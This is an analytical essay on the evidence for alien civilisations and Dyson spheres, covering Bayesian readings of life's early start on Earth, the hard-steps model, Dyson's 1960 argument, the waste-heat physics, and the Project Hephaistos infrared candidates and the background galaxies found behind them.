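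With factors this small, the prior largely decides the answer. Spiegel and Turner found that a prior uniform in λ, which gives small rates almost no probability, led to the conclusion that life begins easily. A prior uniform in 1/λ, the average waiting time, led to the opposite conclusion. The evidence hardly changed either result. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had concluded in 2002 that life is probably common on Earth-like planets, and Spiegel and Turner traced that result to an implicit prior that favoured high rates.

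Spiegel and Turner prefer a log-uniform prior, since nobody knows even the order of magnitude of λ. This prior still requires a lowest rate, and they offer three choices, roughly equivalent to life arising once per 200 stars, once in the Galaxy and once in the observable universe. The table uses their optimistic case and a highest rate of 1,000 per billion years. The 12% is their figure, and the other two posteriors come from applying their likelihood to the wider priors.

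| Lowest rate considered (per billion years) | Prior probability that λ is below 1 | Posterior probability that λ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 12% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | about 25% |
| 10⁻²² | 88% | about 40% |

Life's early start on Earth lowers the probability of slow rates in every row, but a forecaster who considered very slow rates plausible beforehand is still quite uncertain.

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long evolution takes to produce intelligence. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that time as another unknown. He derived a minimum for the odds that life begins quickly rather than slowly, supposing that intelligence develops slowly in both cases. Let T be the whole period in which Earth can support complex life, which he puts at 5.304 billion years, and let t be the time from the first oceans to the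 earliest evidence of life.

If both developments are slow, the wait for life and the wait for intelligence can take any pair of values that add up to less than T, and all such pairs are about equally likely. On a graph with one wait on each axis, they fill a triangle of area T²/2. Life began at some unknown moment within the period t, so our evidence pins each wait down to an interval of length t. That is a square of area t² on the graph, and its probability is t² divided by T²/2, or 2t²/T². If life begins almost at once, only the wait for intelligence varies. It falls in the right interval with probability t/T. Dividing t/T by 2t²/T² gives

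odds of a quick start against a slow one ≥ T / 2t

If intelligence usually develops faster than this, the odds are higher, so the formula gives a minimum. The formula applies when the earliest evidence of life dates from within about 0.9 billion years of the oceans forming, and Kipping has a longer version for later dates. In 2020 he used microfossils 3.465 billion years old, which gave odds of 2.8 to 1. His 2025 paper uses three older dates.

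| Evidence | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stromatolites in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals, with a ratio of isotopes that suggests life | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

The last universal common ancestor is the most recent organism from which all known life descends. Researchers dated it from the differences accumulated between copies of genes that duplicated before it lived, and calibrated the result with fossils and isotopes. The uncertainty in that date alone makes the odds range from about 10 to 1 to about 18 to 1. Statisticians conventionally call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence.

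Kipping tested how much his other inputs affect the odds. With the date of 4.2 billion years ago, the odds stay above 11 to 1 for any lifespan of the biosphere. They would still be at least 10.4 to 1 even if an unknown civilisation had existed on Earth 350 million years ago. He cautions that the date is a recent estimate that may turn out to be wrong, and that his result does not show how rare Earth's conditions are.

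The assumption of a constant rate also matters more than his checks suggest. If the chemistry needed to start life had lasted only 300 million years after the oceans formed, even a very rare origin would have had to happen in that time. It would have happened by 4.2 billion years ago in about two thirds of cases, and the odds would drop to about 1.5 to 1. The figure of 13 is close to the factor of 15 that Spiegel and Turner found in their optimistic case and called borderline. The older date makes an optimistic case more credible, but a forecaster who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a quick start should still give odds of about 77 to 1 against it.

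A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence. Our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth, but not that life also began independently on Mars or began twice on Earth. The selection effect would not apply to such a discovery, which would make very small values of λ improbable under any reasonable prior.

### Does life on Earth count as evidence?

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, accepts that the early date may be a selection effect, but he thinks life's existence on Earth is itself evidence that life begins easily. Carter's reasoning gives this fact a likelihood of 1 whether the origin of life (abiogenesis) is easy or hard, since we were certain to find life here. Whitmire replies that the same reasoning would make every known fact useless as evidence. If a coin has landed heads three times, we are now certain that it did, yet we still compare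 the probability of three heads from a fair coin, 1/8, with the probability from a biased one. Philosophers call the question of how known facts can support a theory the problem of old evidence. Einstein also used a known fact as evidence for general relativity, since astronomers had found the shift in Mercury's orbit long before his theory explained it.

Whitmire therefore asks how probable life on Earth was before it began. He argues that the probability was close to 1 if abiogenesis is easy and less than 1/10 if it is hard. His reason is that the time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so the two would be similar only by coincidence. As a check, he compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the length of a year and found only 38 within a factor of ten. If abiogenesis typically takes either much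 less time than a planet has (easy) or much more (hard), life on Earth favours easy abiogenesis by more than 10 to 1. With equal priors, the probability that abiogenesis is easy is above 0.91.

He supports this with an analogy. Suppose your parents' chance of conceiving in a year was 0.01 if they used contraception and 0.85 if they did not. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, your existence makes it 99% probable that they did not use it.

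That answer is right, but the analogy differs from the case of life because the world contains both kinds of couple. Out of 1,000 couples of each kind, 850 without contraception and 10 with it will conceive in a year, so nearly all the children who ask the question have parents who used no contraception. Easy and hard abiogenesis, by contrast, are competing hypotheses about all planets. A closer parallel would be a world in which conception is either easy for every couple or hard for every couple. Children would exist in either case, and each could observe that they were conceived.

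Whitmire considers a general version like this one and still concludes that conception is probably easy. That conclusion requires favouring the world with more children because it has more children, which is the self-indication assumption again. Whitmire mentions that assumption as a separate argument for his view and notes that it is controversial. His coin example avoids the problem only because somebody would have been there to report tails.

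Baak and Snoek base their lower limit on Whitmire's argument, but they don't need it. Brewer and colleagues get the same kind of limit while still accounting for the selection effect, because our existence is evidence against hypotheses under which nobody would exist anywhere.

Brewer and colleagues draw a different conclusion from life's early start than Whitmire does, though they do not discuss his work. Their likelihood combines the existence of any observers, the date at which we exist and the date at which life began, which they assume was 0.5 billion years after Earth formed. If planets stay suitable for life for ten billion years, the best-fitting rate is about two origins of life per billion years. The likelihood at that rate is only about seven times its value at rates thousands of times lower. At still lower rates, the likelihood stays flat until the rate is so small that the universe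 would probably contain no life. They conclude that life's early start does not rule out low rates.

I think a forecaster should side with them here, while giving the self-indication assumption some weight, because philosophers have not settled the matter.

### The late arrival of intelligence

The first link needs a civilisation as well as life, and Earth's dates suggest that intelligent life is rare. It took more than four billion of Earth's roughly five billion habitable years to appear. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out Carter's argument from this timing. The time that evolution typically takes to produce intelligence could be much shorter than the life of a star, about equal to it, or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared early. If it were about equal, two unrelated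 processes would happen to match. Carter chose the third possibility, in which most planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, it must appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, and it will usually appear late.

Carter proposed that evolution takes so long because it has to pass through several hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines a hard step as one that would eventually happen given unlimited time but is improbable in the time available. For example, you are likely to throw two sixes in a row with a die if you have hundreds of throws, but unlikely to if you have only a dozen.

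The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so the chance of completing n of them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If there are five, only one in 32 of the planets that ever complete them all will have done so by halfway through the habitable period. On planets that complete them all, the steps are on average evenly spaced, and the last comes n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period.

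Carter first thought that Earth was about halfway through its habitable period, which suggests one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the estimated time remaining to about a billion years. On that estimate, Earth is about five sixths of the way through that period, which fits five steps, though he considers anything from four to eight reasonable. His six candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. He suggests that life may have begun on Mars, which would allow time for the extra step.

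The rates of the individual steps cancel out of these formulas, so the dates can suggest how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was. A step that succeeds on one planet in 20 leaves much the same pattern of dates as one that succeeds on one planet in a billion.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the steps and estimated how long each typically takes. Their prior for each duration was log-uniform, from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years (roughly the time a bacterium needs to divide) to 10¹⁰ billion years. The table shows their result for three steps: the origin of life, cells with nuclei and intelligence.

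| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all three steps | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

Earth's dates make quick steps very improbable, because quick steps would not have taken hundreds of millions of years. The dates are almost no evidence against slow steps, because observers on a lucky planet would see similar dates. The posterior is therefore close to the slow part of the prior, and the small numbers in the table depend on a prior that allowed steps to take up to 10¹⁰ billion years. The prior would have to limit steps to about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability to a success rate above 1 in 10. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that this limit is unrealistically low, because a step may need a precise combination of many rare events,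 and the time to find it by chance grows exponentially with the number of events.

They accept that the self-indication assumption would reverse their result, but leave it out because it would also favour any bizarre theory that predicts enough observers, such as one in which every planet has an enormous number of copies.

Using similar dates, Kipping found much weaker evidence in 2020, with odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely emerge if Earth's history ran again. He treats everything after the origin of life as a single process, and his prior gives success and failure equal weight instead of spreading probability over slow rates that span many orders of magnitude. Both analyses rule out intelligence that evolves very quickly, and they differ mostly in their assumptions about how slowly it might evolve.

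The hard-steps model also assumes that nothing else would have delayed us. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that conditions on Earth did. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest settlements, people can live permanently only where there is at least about 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years. Open fires need nearly 88% of today's level, so industry like ours also became possible only after oxygen rose that high. On this view, we appeared soon after the planet became fit for us, and the calculation should not start from when the first oceans formed.

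Mills and colleagues also question the main reason for thinking that particular steps were improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic organs by absorbing bacteria, which biologists long thought had happened only once. They now know that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and vanished a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

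A step can also remain unique because the organisms that first take it may outcompete newcomers or change the environment in ways that prevent it from happening again. Life began without free oxygen, but photosynthesis has since added oxygen to the air, so new life would now struggle to begin in the same way.

Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not refuted it. Carter had already answered the point about oxygen in 2007 by treating its rise as the result of one of the hard steps. The disagreement is then about whether oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis had evolved, and whether photosynthesis itself was likely to evolve. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the rise of oxygen needs only time, but they accept that if it was improbable, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones. Telescopes that analyse the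 atmospheres of Earth-like planets could help to settle this, because finding oxygen produced by life on many of these planets would show that the steps up to that point are not rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a model with a similar delay, in which the last two of their steps became possible only in the past 800 million years. The evidence for quick steps grew, but with the same wide prior as before, more than 60% of the posterior still lay on success rates below 1 in 10¹². Once oxygen explains the late date, that date is evidence neither for nor against hard steps.

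### A figure for the first link

To turn a chance per planet into a probability for the link, a forecaster needs the number of habitable planets in the Galaxy. Baak and Snoek start from a calculation by Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan, whose figures imply about one habitable planet for every five stars, or roughly 60 billion in the Galaxy. The link is then very likely to hold if the chance per planet is well above 1 in 60 billion, and very unlikely if it is well below. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the Galaxy would produce about 60 civilisations on average, while if it is 1 in 10¹³, the probability of even one is about 0.6%.

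The change from almost certain to almost impossible takes place within a few factors of ten, while the plausible values for the chance per planet span more than twenty. The probability of the link is therefore roughly the share of the forecaster's belief that lies above 1 in 60 billion, and that share depends on which of the arguments above the forecaster accepts:

- **Ignorance, with our existence as the only limit.** A log-uniform prior from 1 in 4 × 10²¹ (one civilisation, on average, in the observable universe) up to 1 puts about half of its probability above the threshold, so the link gets about 0.5.
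- **Three hard steps, with the prior of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.** About 6% of the posterior lies above 1 in 10¹², so the link gets about 0.05. If the forecaster also discards chances below 1 in 10²⁴, on the ground that somebody had to exist in the observable universe, this rises to about 0.2.
- **No hard steps, as Mills and colleagues propose.** The link is close to 1, even if only one habitable planet in a million starts out enough like Earth.

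There is strong evidence that life on Earth started quickly, but this doesn't show that civilisations are common. Even if life begins on every suitable planet, intelligence and cells with nuclei could still be rare enough to leave the Galaxy without other civilisations.

I would enter 0.5, with a range from 0.05 to nearly 1. The 0.5 averages two cases, one in which the Galaxy has almost certainly produced no other civilisation and one in which it may have produced thousands. It doesn't mean that the Galaxy probably has one or two others. Because the two cases have very different consequences for the later links, the forecaster should keep the spread of possible numbers of civilisations alongside the 0.5.

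## Finding support for claims about alien technology and motives

Links 2 to 6 of the Dyson sphere chain concern what a civilisation does once it exists. For each claim, a forecaster should ask what would still support it if human history had gone differently. There are four kinds of support, and some apply much more widely than others.

### Four grades of support

Physical law is the most widely applicable basis for claims about alien civilisations. Light from distant galaxies shows the same patterns of spectral lines as light from gases in a laboratory, which is good evidence that atoms there obey the same laws. A claim that follows from physics alone holds for every civilisation, whatever its members are made of or want.

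On any planet where things reproduce, vary and pass on their differences, the better reproducers become more common. Predicting particular traits takes more evidence, which biologists look for in convergent evolution, where separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, for example, each evolved powered flight. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) argues that we should take seriously the idea that aliens are active on Earth, and cites research showing that multicellular bodies and high intelligence both evolved repeatedly. He quotes the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who thinks that if our ancestors had not walked out of Africa, similar tool users would sooner or later have come out of South America.

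Cases of convergent evolution are less independent than they look. Octopuses and humans evolved large brains separately, but both inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. Flies, squid and mice use versions of the same gene, Pax6, when they develop eyes. All of these lineages share one origin, and nearly all animals depend on the same oxygen-rich air. Convergence is good evidence of how animals like Earth's evolve when they face a common problem, but much weaker evidence that anything like an animal evolves elsewhere. No second lineage has smelted metal or built a radio transmitter, so there are no convergent examples of such technology.

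Economic pressure affects anything that has aims and limited means. If two energy sources serve an aim equally well and one takes half the resources, a civilisation will tend to use that one, especially where groups compete. But a forecaster has to know what resources each source takes, which depends on local materials and on what the civilisation has already invented. Lane compares the Viking longship with the Polynesian catamaran, and the Chinese wheelbarrow with the European one. In each pair, people with the same problem came up with different designs. He expects complex technologies from separately evolved civilisations to differ even more, because there are far more possible complex designs than simple ones. Claims that civilisations share a problem therefore usually have better support than claims that they share a solution.

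Human history alone is the weakest support for a claim about aliens, since it shows only that something can happen. Some inventions arose more than once, as when farmers in the Near East, China and Mexico domesticated plants independently, but industry based on science arose once and spread by copying. Shkurko accepts that science as an institution is recent and not universal among human societies, but thinks intelligent beings living in communities would invent it sooner or later. He points out that countries as different as the Soviet Union, Japan and Sweden have all sustained it. That is evidence that science is easy to adopt, and he distinguishes this from being easy to invent.

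Most predictions need several kinds of support. Mariscal's rule is that a claim applies only as widely as the least general fact in its justification, so a prediction gets the same grade as the weakest support it needs.

### Dyson's argument of 1960

The argument for enclosing a star fits on about a page. Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, reasoned as follows:

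1. Industry develops in far less time than stars take to evolve. Any beings we observe have therefore almost certainly existed for millions of years and have far better technology than ours.
2. It is a reasonable working hypothesis that they have expanded to "the limits set by Malthusian principles", meaning until they run short of resources.
3. Nobody knows what conditions they face, so he takes the Solar System as the model.
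4. Matter and energy set the limits there. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the planet Jupiter contains about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms of material.
5. Population and industry could grow by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years, at 1% a year.
6. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years.
7. Spread around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, Jupiter's material would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using sunlight.
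8. Within a few thousand years of starting industrial development, any intelligent species should therefore occupy an artificial biosphere that completely surrounds its star.

Such an object would be dark, about as large as Earth's orbit, and between 200 and 300 K (−73 to 27 °C). It would glow at wavelengths of around 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), in a band that Earth's atmosphere lets through. Dyson proposed looking for these "infrared stars", and for unexplained infrared light near visible stars, since some builders might lack the material to finish the structure.

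Steps 4 to 7 are physics and arithmetic, and they show that the project is possible. At step 3, Dyson said he was describing only what "may have happened in other systems", but by step 8 he says that any intelligent species "should" follow this history. His only support for the stronger claim is the Malthusian pressure of step 2, which he qualifies with "barring accidents". Dyson also found it remarkable that the time growth takes, Jupiter's mass, the Sun's output and the thickness of a habitable layer all fit together. That agreement helps to show that the solar system could supply a Dyson sphere, but it isn't evidence that anyone would want one.

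### Why a Dyson sphere must glow

Suppose collectors completely surround the Sun at Earth's distance and the inhabitants use all the energy. Whatever they use it for, it ends up as heat. If heat left more slowly than sunlight arrived, the structure would get hotter, and a hotter surface radiates more. The structure therefore settles at the temperature at which it radiates energy as fast as sunlight delivers it.

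A perfectly radiating surface emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The outside of a sphere of radius R has an area of 4πR². If L is the Sun's output, then

L = 4πR² × σT⁴

If L is the Sun's output, 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, and R is the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, each square metre of the shell must radiate 1,361 watts. Dividing by the Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ and taking the fourth root gives T ≈ 394 K, or about 120 °C. At Dyson's distance, twice as far out, the shell has four times the area and its temperature is 278 K, or 5 °C. A shell at that temperature emits most strongly at about 10 microns.

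The builders of a sphere around the Sun could not avoid giving off heat for long by storing the energy, because even dismantling Jupiter would absorb only 800 years of the Sun's output. They could beam some of the energy away, but an ideal engine running between the Sun's surface, at 5,800 K, and a sphere at 300 K would still have to give off about 5% of its intake as heat.

The claim that a Dyson sphere gives off waste heat therefore has the highest grade. The claim that it glows at 10 microns has a lower grade because the temperature depends on the sphere's size. A sphere a tenth as wide as Earth's orbit would be at about 1,250 K and glow most strongly near 2 microns, while one a hundred times as wide as the orbit would be at about 39 K and glow most strongly near 74 microns. Wright lists proposals for both very hot and very cold spheres. Dyson's range of 200 to 300 K follows from his assumption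 that the builders live there and need roughly the temperatures we do.

### Growth and the choice of starlight

Shkurko cites 439 exajoules as humanity's energy consumption in 2021, an average of about 1.4 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun's output is about 27 trillion times larger. If consumption grew 1% a year, it would match that output in about 3,100 years, and at 0.1% in about 31,000. Both times are short compared with the life of a star, so Dyson's argument depends on growth continuing to that level, not on his choice of rate.

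Human energy use has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1800, or about five doublings, and reaching the Sun's output would take about 45 more doublings. After about 900 years of 1% annual growth, humanity would use as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun. If that energy came from nuclear fuel, the planet would have to radiate twice as much heat as now, which would warm it by nearly 50 °C. A civilisation must therefore stop increasing its energy use or move its industry off the planet, but physics doesn't determine which.

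*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* offers a broader reason to expect growth. It argues that life can grow exponentially until a shortage or some other limit stops it, and that intelligence implies an ability to overcome such limits. Every organism ever studied supports the claim about life, though in each case a limit did stop the growth, usually soon. The evidence for the claim about intelligence comes from one species over a few centuries.

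Even the evidence from that one species is mixed. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s, birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half of the world's countries, and the United Nations expects the human population to peak this century. Lane notes that longer lifespans go with lower fertility and expects advanced civilisations to have very long-lived members, which would weaken the Malthusian pressure in Dyson's second step. Selection could still favour growth. If a civilisation splits into independent groups and some keep growing, those groups will eventually use most of the energy, even if most groups prefer to stop. This argument holds only if the groups that stop cannot restrain the ones that grow.

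The Ĝ paper argues for starlight on economic grounds. A star like the Sun supplies about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for some ten billion years, and nobody has to find or carry fuel. Fusion is a serious alternative. Fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen would match the Sun's output for about 70 million years, and Dyson already assumed that the builders could take Jupiter apart. Wright's review also includes proposals to draw energy from black holes and from the solar wind, the stream of particles that a star sheds. Nobody has done the engineering needed to tell which source would take the least effort to use. Humanity's recent turn to solar panels shows only that solar power is cheap on the surface of a planet with a clear view of its star and factories nearby.

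Applied to the chain, the grades look like this:

| Link | Main support | Weakest necessary support |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The civilisation lasts | A few centuries of industry on Earth | Human history |
| 3. Its energy use outgrows its planet | Life's tendency to expand, and industrial growth | Human history |
| 4. It turns to starlight | The size and lifetime of the supply | Guesses about cost, taken from human engineering |
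| 5. It captures a noticeable amount | Waste heat, once the light is captured | Human history, since the amount depends on growth |
| 6. The structure stands when we look | Orbital mechanics | Human experience of what lasts without repair |

A forecaster who finds link 4 weak can look for a search that doesn't need it. A civilisation that ran on fusion would also give off waste heat as infrared light, but it wouldn't dim its star. The Ĝ search for waste heat from other galaxies assumes only that energy is conserved, that the laws of thermodynamics hold, and that nobody can travel much faster than light. Under those assumptions, large energy use would be visible, though links 2 and 3 must still hold for any civilisation to use that much energy.

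### What the infrared searches found

Astronomers could not search widely until satellites surveyed the sky in the infrared. The first, IRAS, found many bright infrared sources in the Galaxy, but it was hard to tell whether any were artificial. Wright's review describes a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates, and a 2009 all-sky search whose four best candidates were probably distant red giants.

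The largest recent search of individual stars comes from Project Hephaistos at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined brightness measurements of about five million stars from the Gaia (visible light), 2MASS (near infrared) and WISE (mid-infrared) surveys. They looked for partial Dyson spheres, which would make a star slightly too faint in visible light and much too bright in the infrared. After filtering out known kinds of object that look similar, they had seven candidates, labelled A to G. All were M-dwarfs within about 1,000 light years, and in the best-fitting models the collectors captured about 7% to 17% of each star's light.

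One of two natural explanations to check was warm dust, which is common around young stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones, H to J. The masses, sizes and surface gravities were normal for mature M-dwarfs, and the stars whose spectra they took showed no sign of youth.

The other explanation was a galaxy that happened to lie behind the star. Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?*, warned of this soon after the candidates appeared. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy that is bright in the mid-infrared but almost invisible at shorter wavelengths would add its light to the star's. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project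 Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) showed that this had happened to candidate G.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Any Dyson sphere warm enough to fit the data would appear less than about 0.01 arcseconds wide, far too small for Webb to separate from its star. But Webb showed a second object about one arcsecond from each star, and the spectra place these second objects billions of light years away. For D, the star contributes about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 microns but only about 2% at 15 microns.

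Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, examined the other candidates by checking whether the infrared light was centred on the star. Together with the earlier results, this leaves the ten as follows:

| Candidates | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb shows a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
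| G | Radio images show an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star |
| B and C | The infrared light is centred on a faint separate object, probably a galaxy |
| A | A radio source, probably a background galaxy, coincides with the star |
| H and J | Ambiguous |
| F and I | No obvious sign of a galaxy |

The last row weakly supports F and I, because the same method found no obvious sign of a galaxy behind D or E.

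Suazo and colleagues had estimated that background galaxies would affect only a minor fraction of their candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues explain why that estimate was too low. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. Suazo and colleagues applied this chance only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them had supplied the infrared light. The chance should therefore have been applied to all five million stars, which gives about 60 cases.

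Sixty is an overestimate, because other filters would have removed many of those galaxies. The remaining impostors best match a rare type called a hot dust-obscured galaxy. If these galaxies account for all seven original candidates, there must be about one in every two square degrees of sky. Surveys have found only about one in every 30 square degrees, but they counted brighter examples, and fainter galaxies are much more numerous. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that such galaxies explain all seven.

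The search has found no Dyson spheres so far, but it hasn't ruled them out among those five million stars. An earlier Hephaistos paper set only weak limits on partial spheres because dusty young stars look so similar to them. Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, reports that Korn expects sharper infrared surveys in the 2030s, which may eventually solve the problem of background galaxies.

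### Explanations from motives

Many writers suggest that astronomers see no aliens because the aliens are afraid of being noticed, have lost interest in space, or have agreed to leave young civilisations alone. Shkurko divides social explanations into three groups, based on civilisations' intentions, their capabilities, or the consequences of their actions. He finds the ones based on intentions the least plausible.

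Shkurko argues from the wide variety of human goals that, if there were many civilisations, at least some would be motivated to explore, communicate or settle.

The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that such a motive would have to apply to every alien species. The Ĝ paper calls overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy". Moore, writing on the website Centauri Dreams about a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, says that one civilisation with an urge to expand could cross the Galaxy in tens of millions of years. The model treats "loud" civilisations, which expand, separately from "quiet" ones, which don't.

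Readers of Moore's essay argued about whether this escapes the problem of projection. One objected that the expanding aliens were almost "Victorian", like the colonising Martians of H. G. Wells. Another answered that Hanson makes no claim about typical aliens, only about the few that expand, because those are the ones that would fill the sky. The first reader then asked whether there are any expansionist octopuses or crows. The question has some force, because human variety shows that members of one expansionist species differ, but not that civilisations vary enough to include an expansionist one. The exception argument also weakens if there are few civilisations, or if something other than a motive affects them all, as the earlier formulas for "some" and "all" imply.

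Shkurko also identifies two obstacles for civilisations that have the right motive. Large projects require many individuals to cooperate, and long ones require a goal to outlast those who chose it. Human institutions plan a few decades ahead at most, while the largest space projects would take centuries or millennia. Political conflict helped secure funding for the Apollo programme, but nobody knows whether conflict could sustain a project for a thousand years. He doubts that these obstacles stop every civilisation, because projects become cheaper as an economy grows and eventually come within reach of small groups.

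A Dyson sphere may need less cooperation than its size suggests. Separate owners could add collectors to a swarm one at a time, each for their own profit, and the sphere would be an unintended result, like smog over a city. Nobody would have to pursue a goal for a thousand years. The case for such a sphere would then depend on economics rather than motives, because each new collector has to be worth building even after millions of others have taken the best orbits.

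Lane uses uncertainty about motives for the opposite purpose. A common argument against alien visitors is that nobody would cross interstellar space just to hide from us. Lane replies that we can know nothing of a civilisation's ultimate goals, so we can't rule this out. But he thinks we can know two of its intermediate goals, survival and obtaining resources, which any rational agent needs because they help with almost any aim. From these goals he infers that a civilisation would gather information about inhabited planets, conceal itself while doing so, and destroy potential rivals before they become dangerous.

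Shkurko and Lane agree that alien motives are uncertain, but they draw different conclusions because they are answering different questions. Civilisations would vary, so it is improbable that all of them hide, but we know so little about any particular civilisation that it is hard to call hiding improbable in its case. Lane's objection to the critics is sound to that extent, but being unable to rule out a motive gives us no reason to think a civilisation has it.

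The two intermediate goals also give Lane's argument less support than it needs. They can conflict, because gathering resources on a large scale gives off waste heat that reveals a civilisation to infrared telescopes. To hide from them, it has to keep its energy use small. How far an agent pursues resources also depends on its ultimate goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems forever may need far more energy than one that wants to tend a single garden. Lane further assumes that a civilisation acts towards outsiders as a single agent, because otherwise there would be "too many degrees of speculative freedom". That is a reason to make the assumption in a theory, but not evidence that it is true.

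### The record of past projections

Ćirković suspects that people imagine alien technology as human technology slightly improved. Four well-known predictions seem to bear him out.

| Prediction | Human technology at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation canals on Mars, 1895 | The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and work began in Panama in 1881 | Spacecraft found no canals |
| Radio signals at the hydrogen frequency, 1959 | Astronomers first detected hydrogen's radio emission in 1951 | No confirmed signal |
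| Laser signals, 1961 | The first laser worked in 1960 | No confirmed signal |
| A light sail as an explanation of 'Oumuamua, 2018 | The first sail between planets flew in 2010, and a project to send sails to the stars began in 2016 | Disputed |

The astronomer Percival Lowell thought he saw a network of straight lines on Mars, and argued that a dying civilisation had dug canals to bring water from the polar ice to its deserts. In 1907 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace answered that Mars was too cold for liquid water and that open canals would lose their water by evaporation. In 1965 the spacecraft Mariner 4 sent back pictures of craters. Lowell's observations were wrong as well as his engineering, since most of the lines were illusions. Wallace could see problems with Lowell's claim decades before a spacecraft reached Mars because he tested the proposed canals against physics.

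The radio proposal is more defensible. The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency that hydrogen atoms emit. Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, so any radio astronomer in the Galaxy would know that frequency. Physics supports the choice of frequency, but the expectation that somebody would broadcast on it assumes human motives. Lane criticises this assumption, saying that the founders of the search attributed their own values to strangers when they imagined a beacon welcoming us to a "community of intelligence". Intelligence analysts call this the mirror image fallacy.

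The physicists Robert Schwartz and Charles Townes made the laser proposal within a year of the first working laser. Townes had helped to invent the laser. Searches for laser pulses, like those at the hydrogen frequency and its multiples, have found nothing, but the Ĝ paper points out that astronomers have covered very little of the range of possible signals. The fourth case, the light sail, came from Loeb, who had worked on the 2016 project.

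These famous examples were chosen because they fit the idea of projection, just as someone could argue that dreams come true by listing only the dreams that did. Other proposals have no close human precedent. Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, which Dyson credited as his source, described stars surrounded by light-trapping structures. The Ĝ paper mentions suggestions that aliens might signal with gravitational waves, or build planet-sized screens whose shapes would show as they crossed their star. A fair test would collect every proposal published over several decades, whether or not it matched a human invention, and count how many followed one by less than, say, 20 years.

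Such a count would probably still find a strong connection, but part of it would be harmless. Nobody could have proposed laser signals before the physics of lasers was known, and that physics holds everywhere. Astronomers also tend to propose searches that their instruments can carry out. The date of an idea shows where it came from but not whether it is true. Of the four predictions in the table, evidence has refuted only one and confirmed none.

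The record of past forecasts is a better guide to how many possibilities people overlook. In 1900 nobody listed laser pulses among the ways to signal between stars, and forecasters now have no reason to think their lists are complete. By the conjunction rule, aliens can't be more likely to signal with lasers than to send signals at all, and each overlooked alternative to lasers widens the gap.

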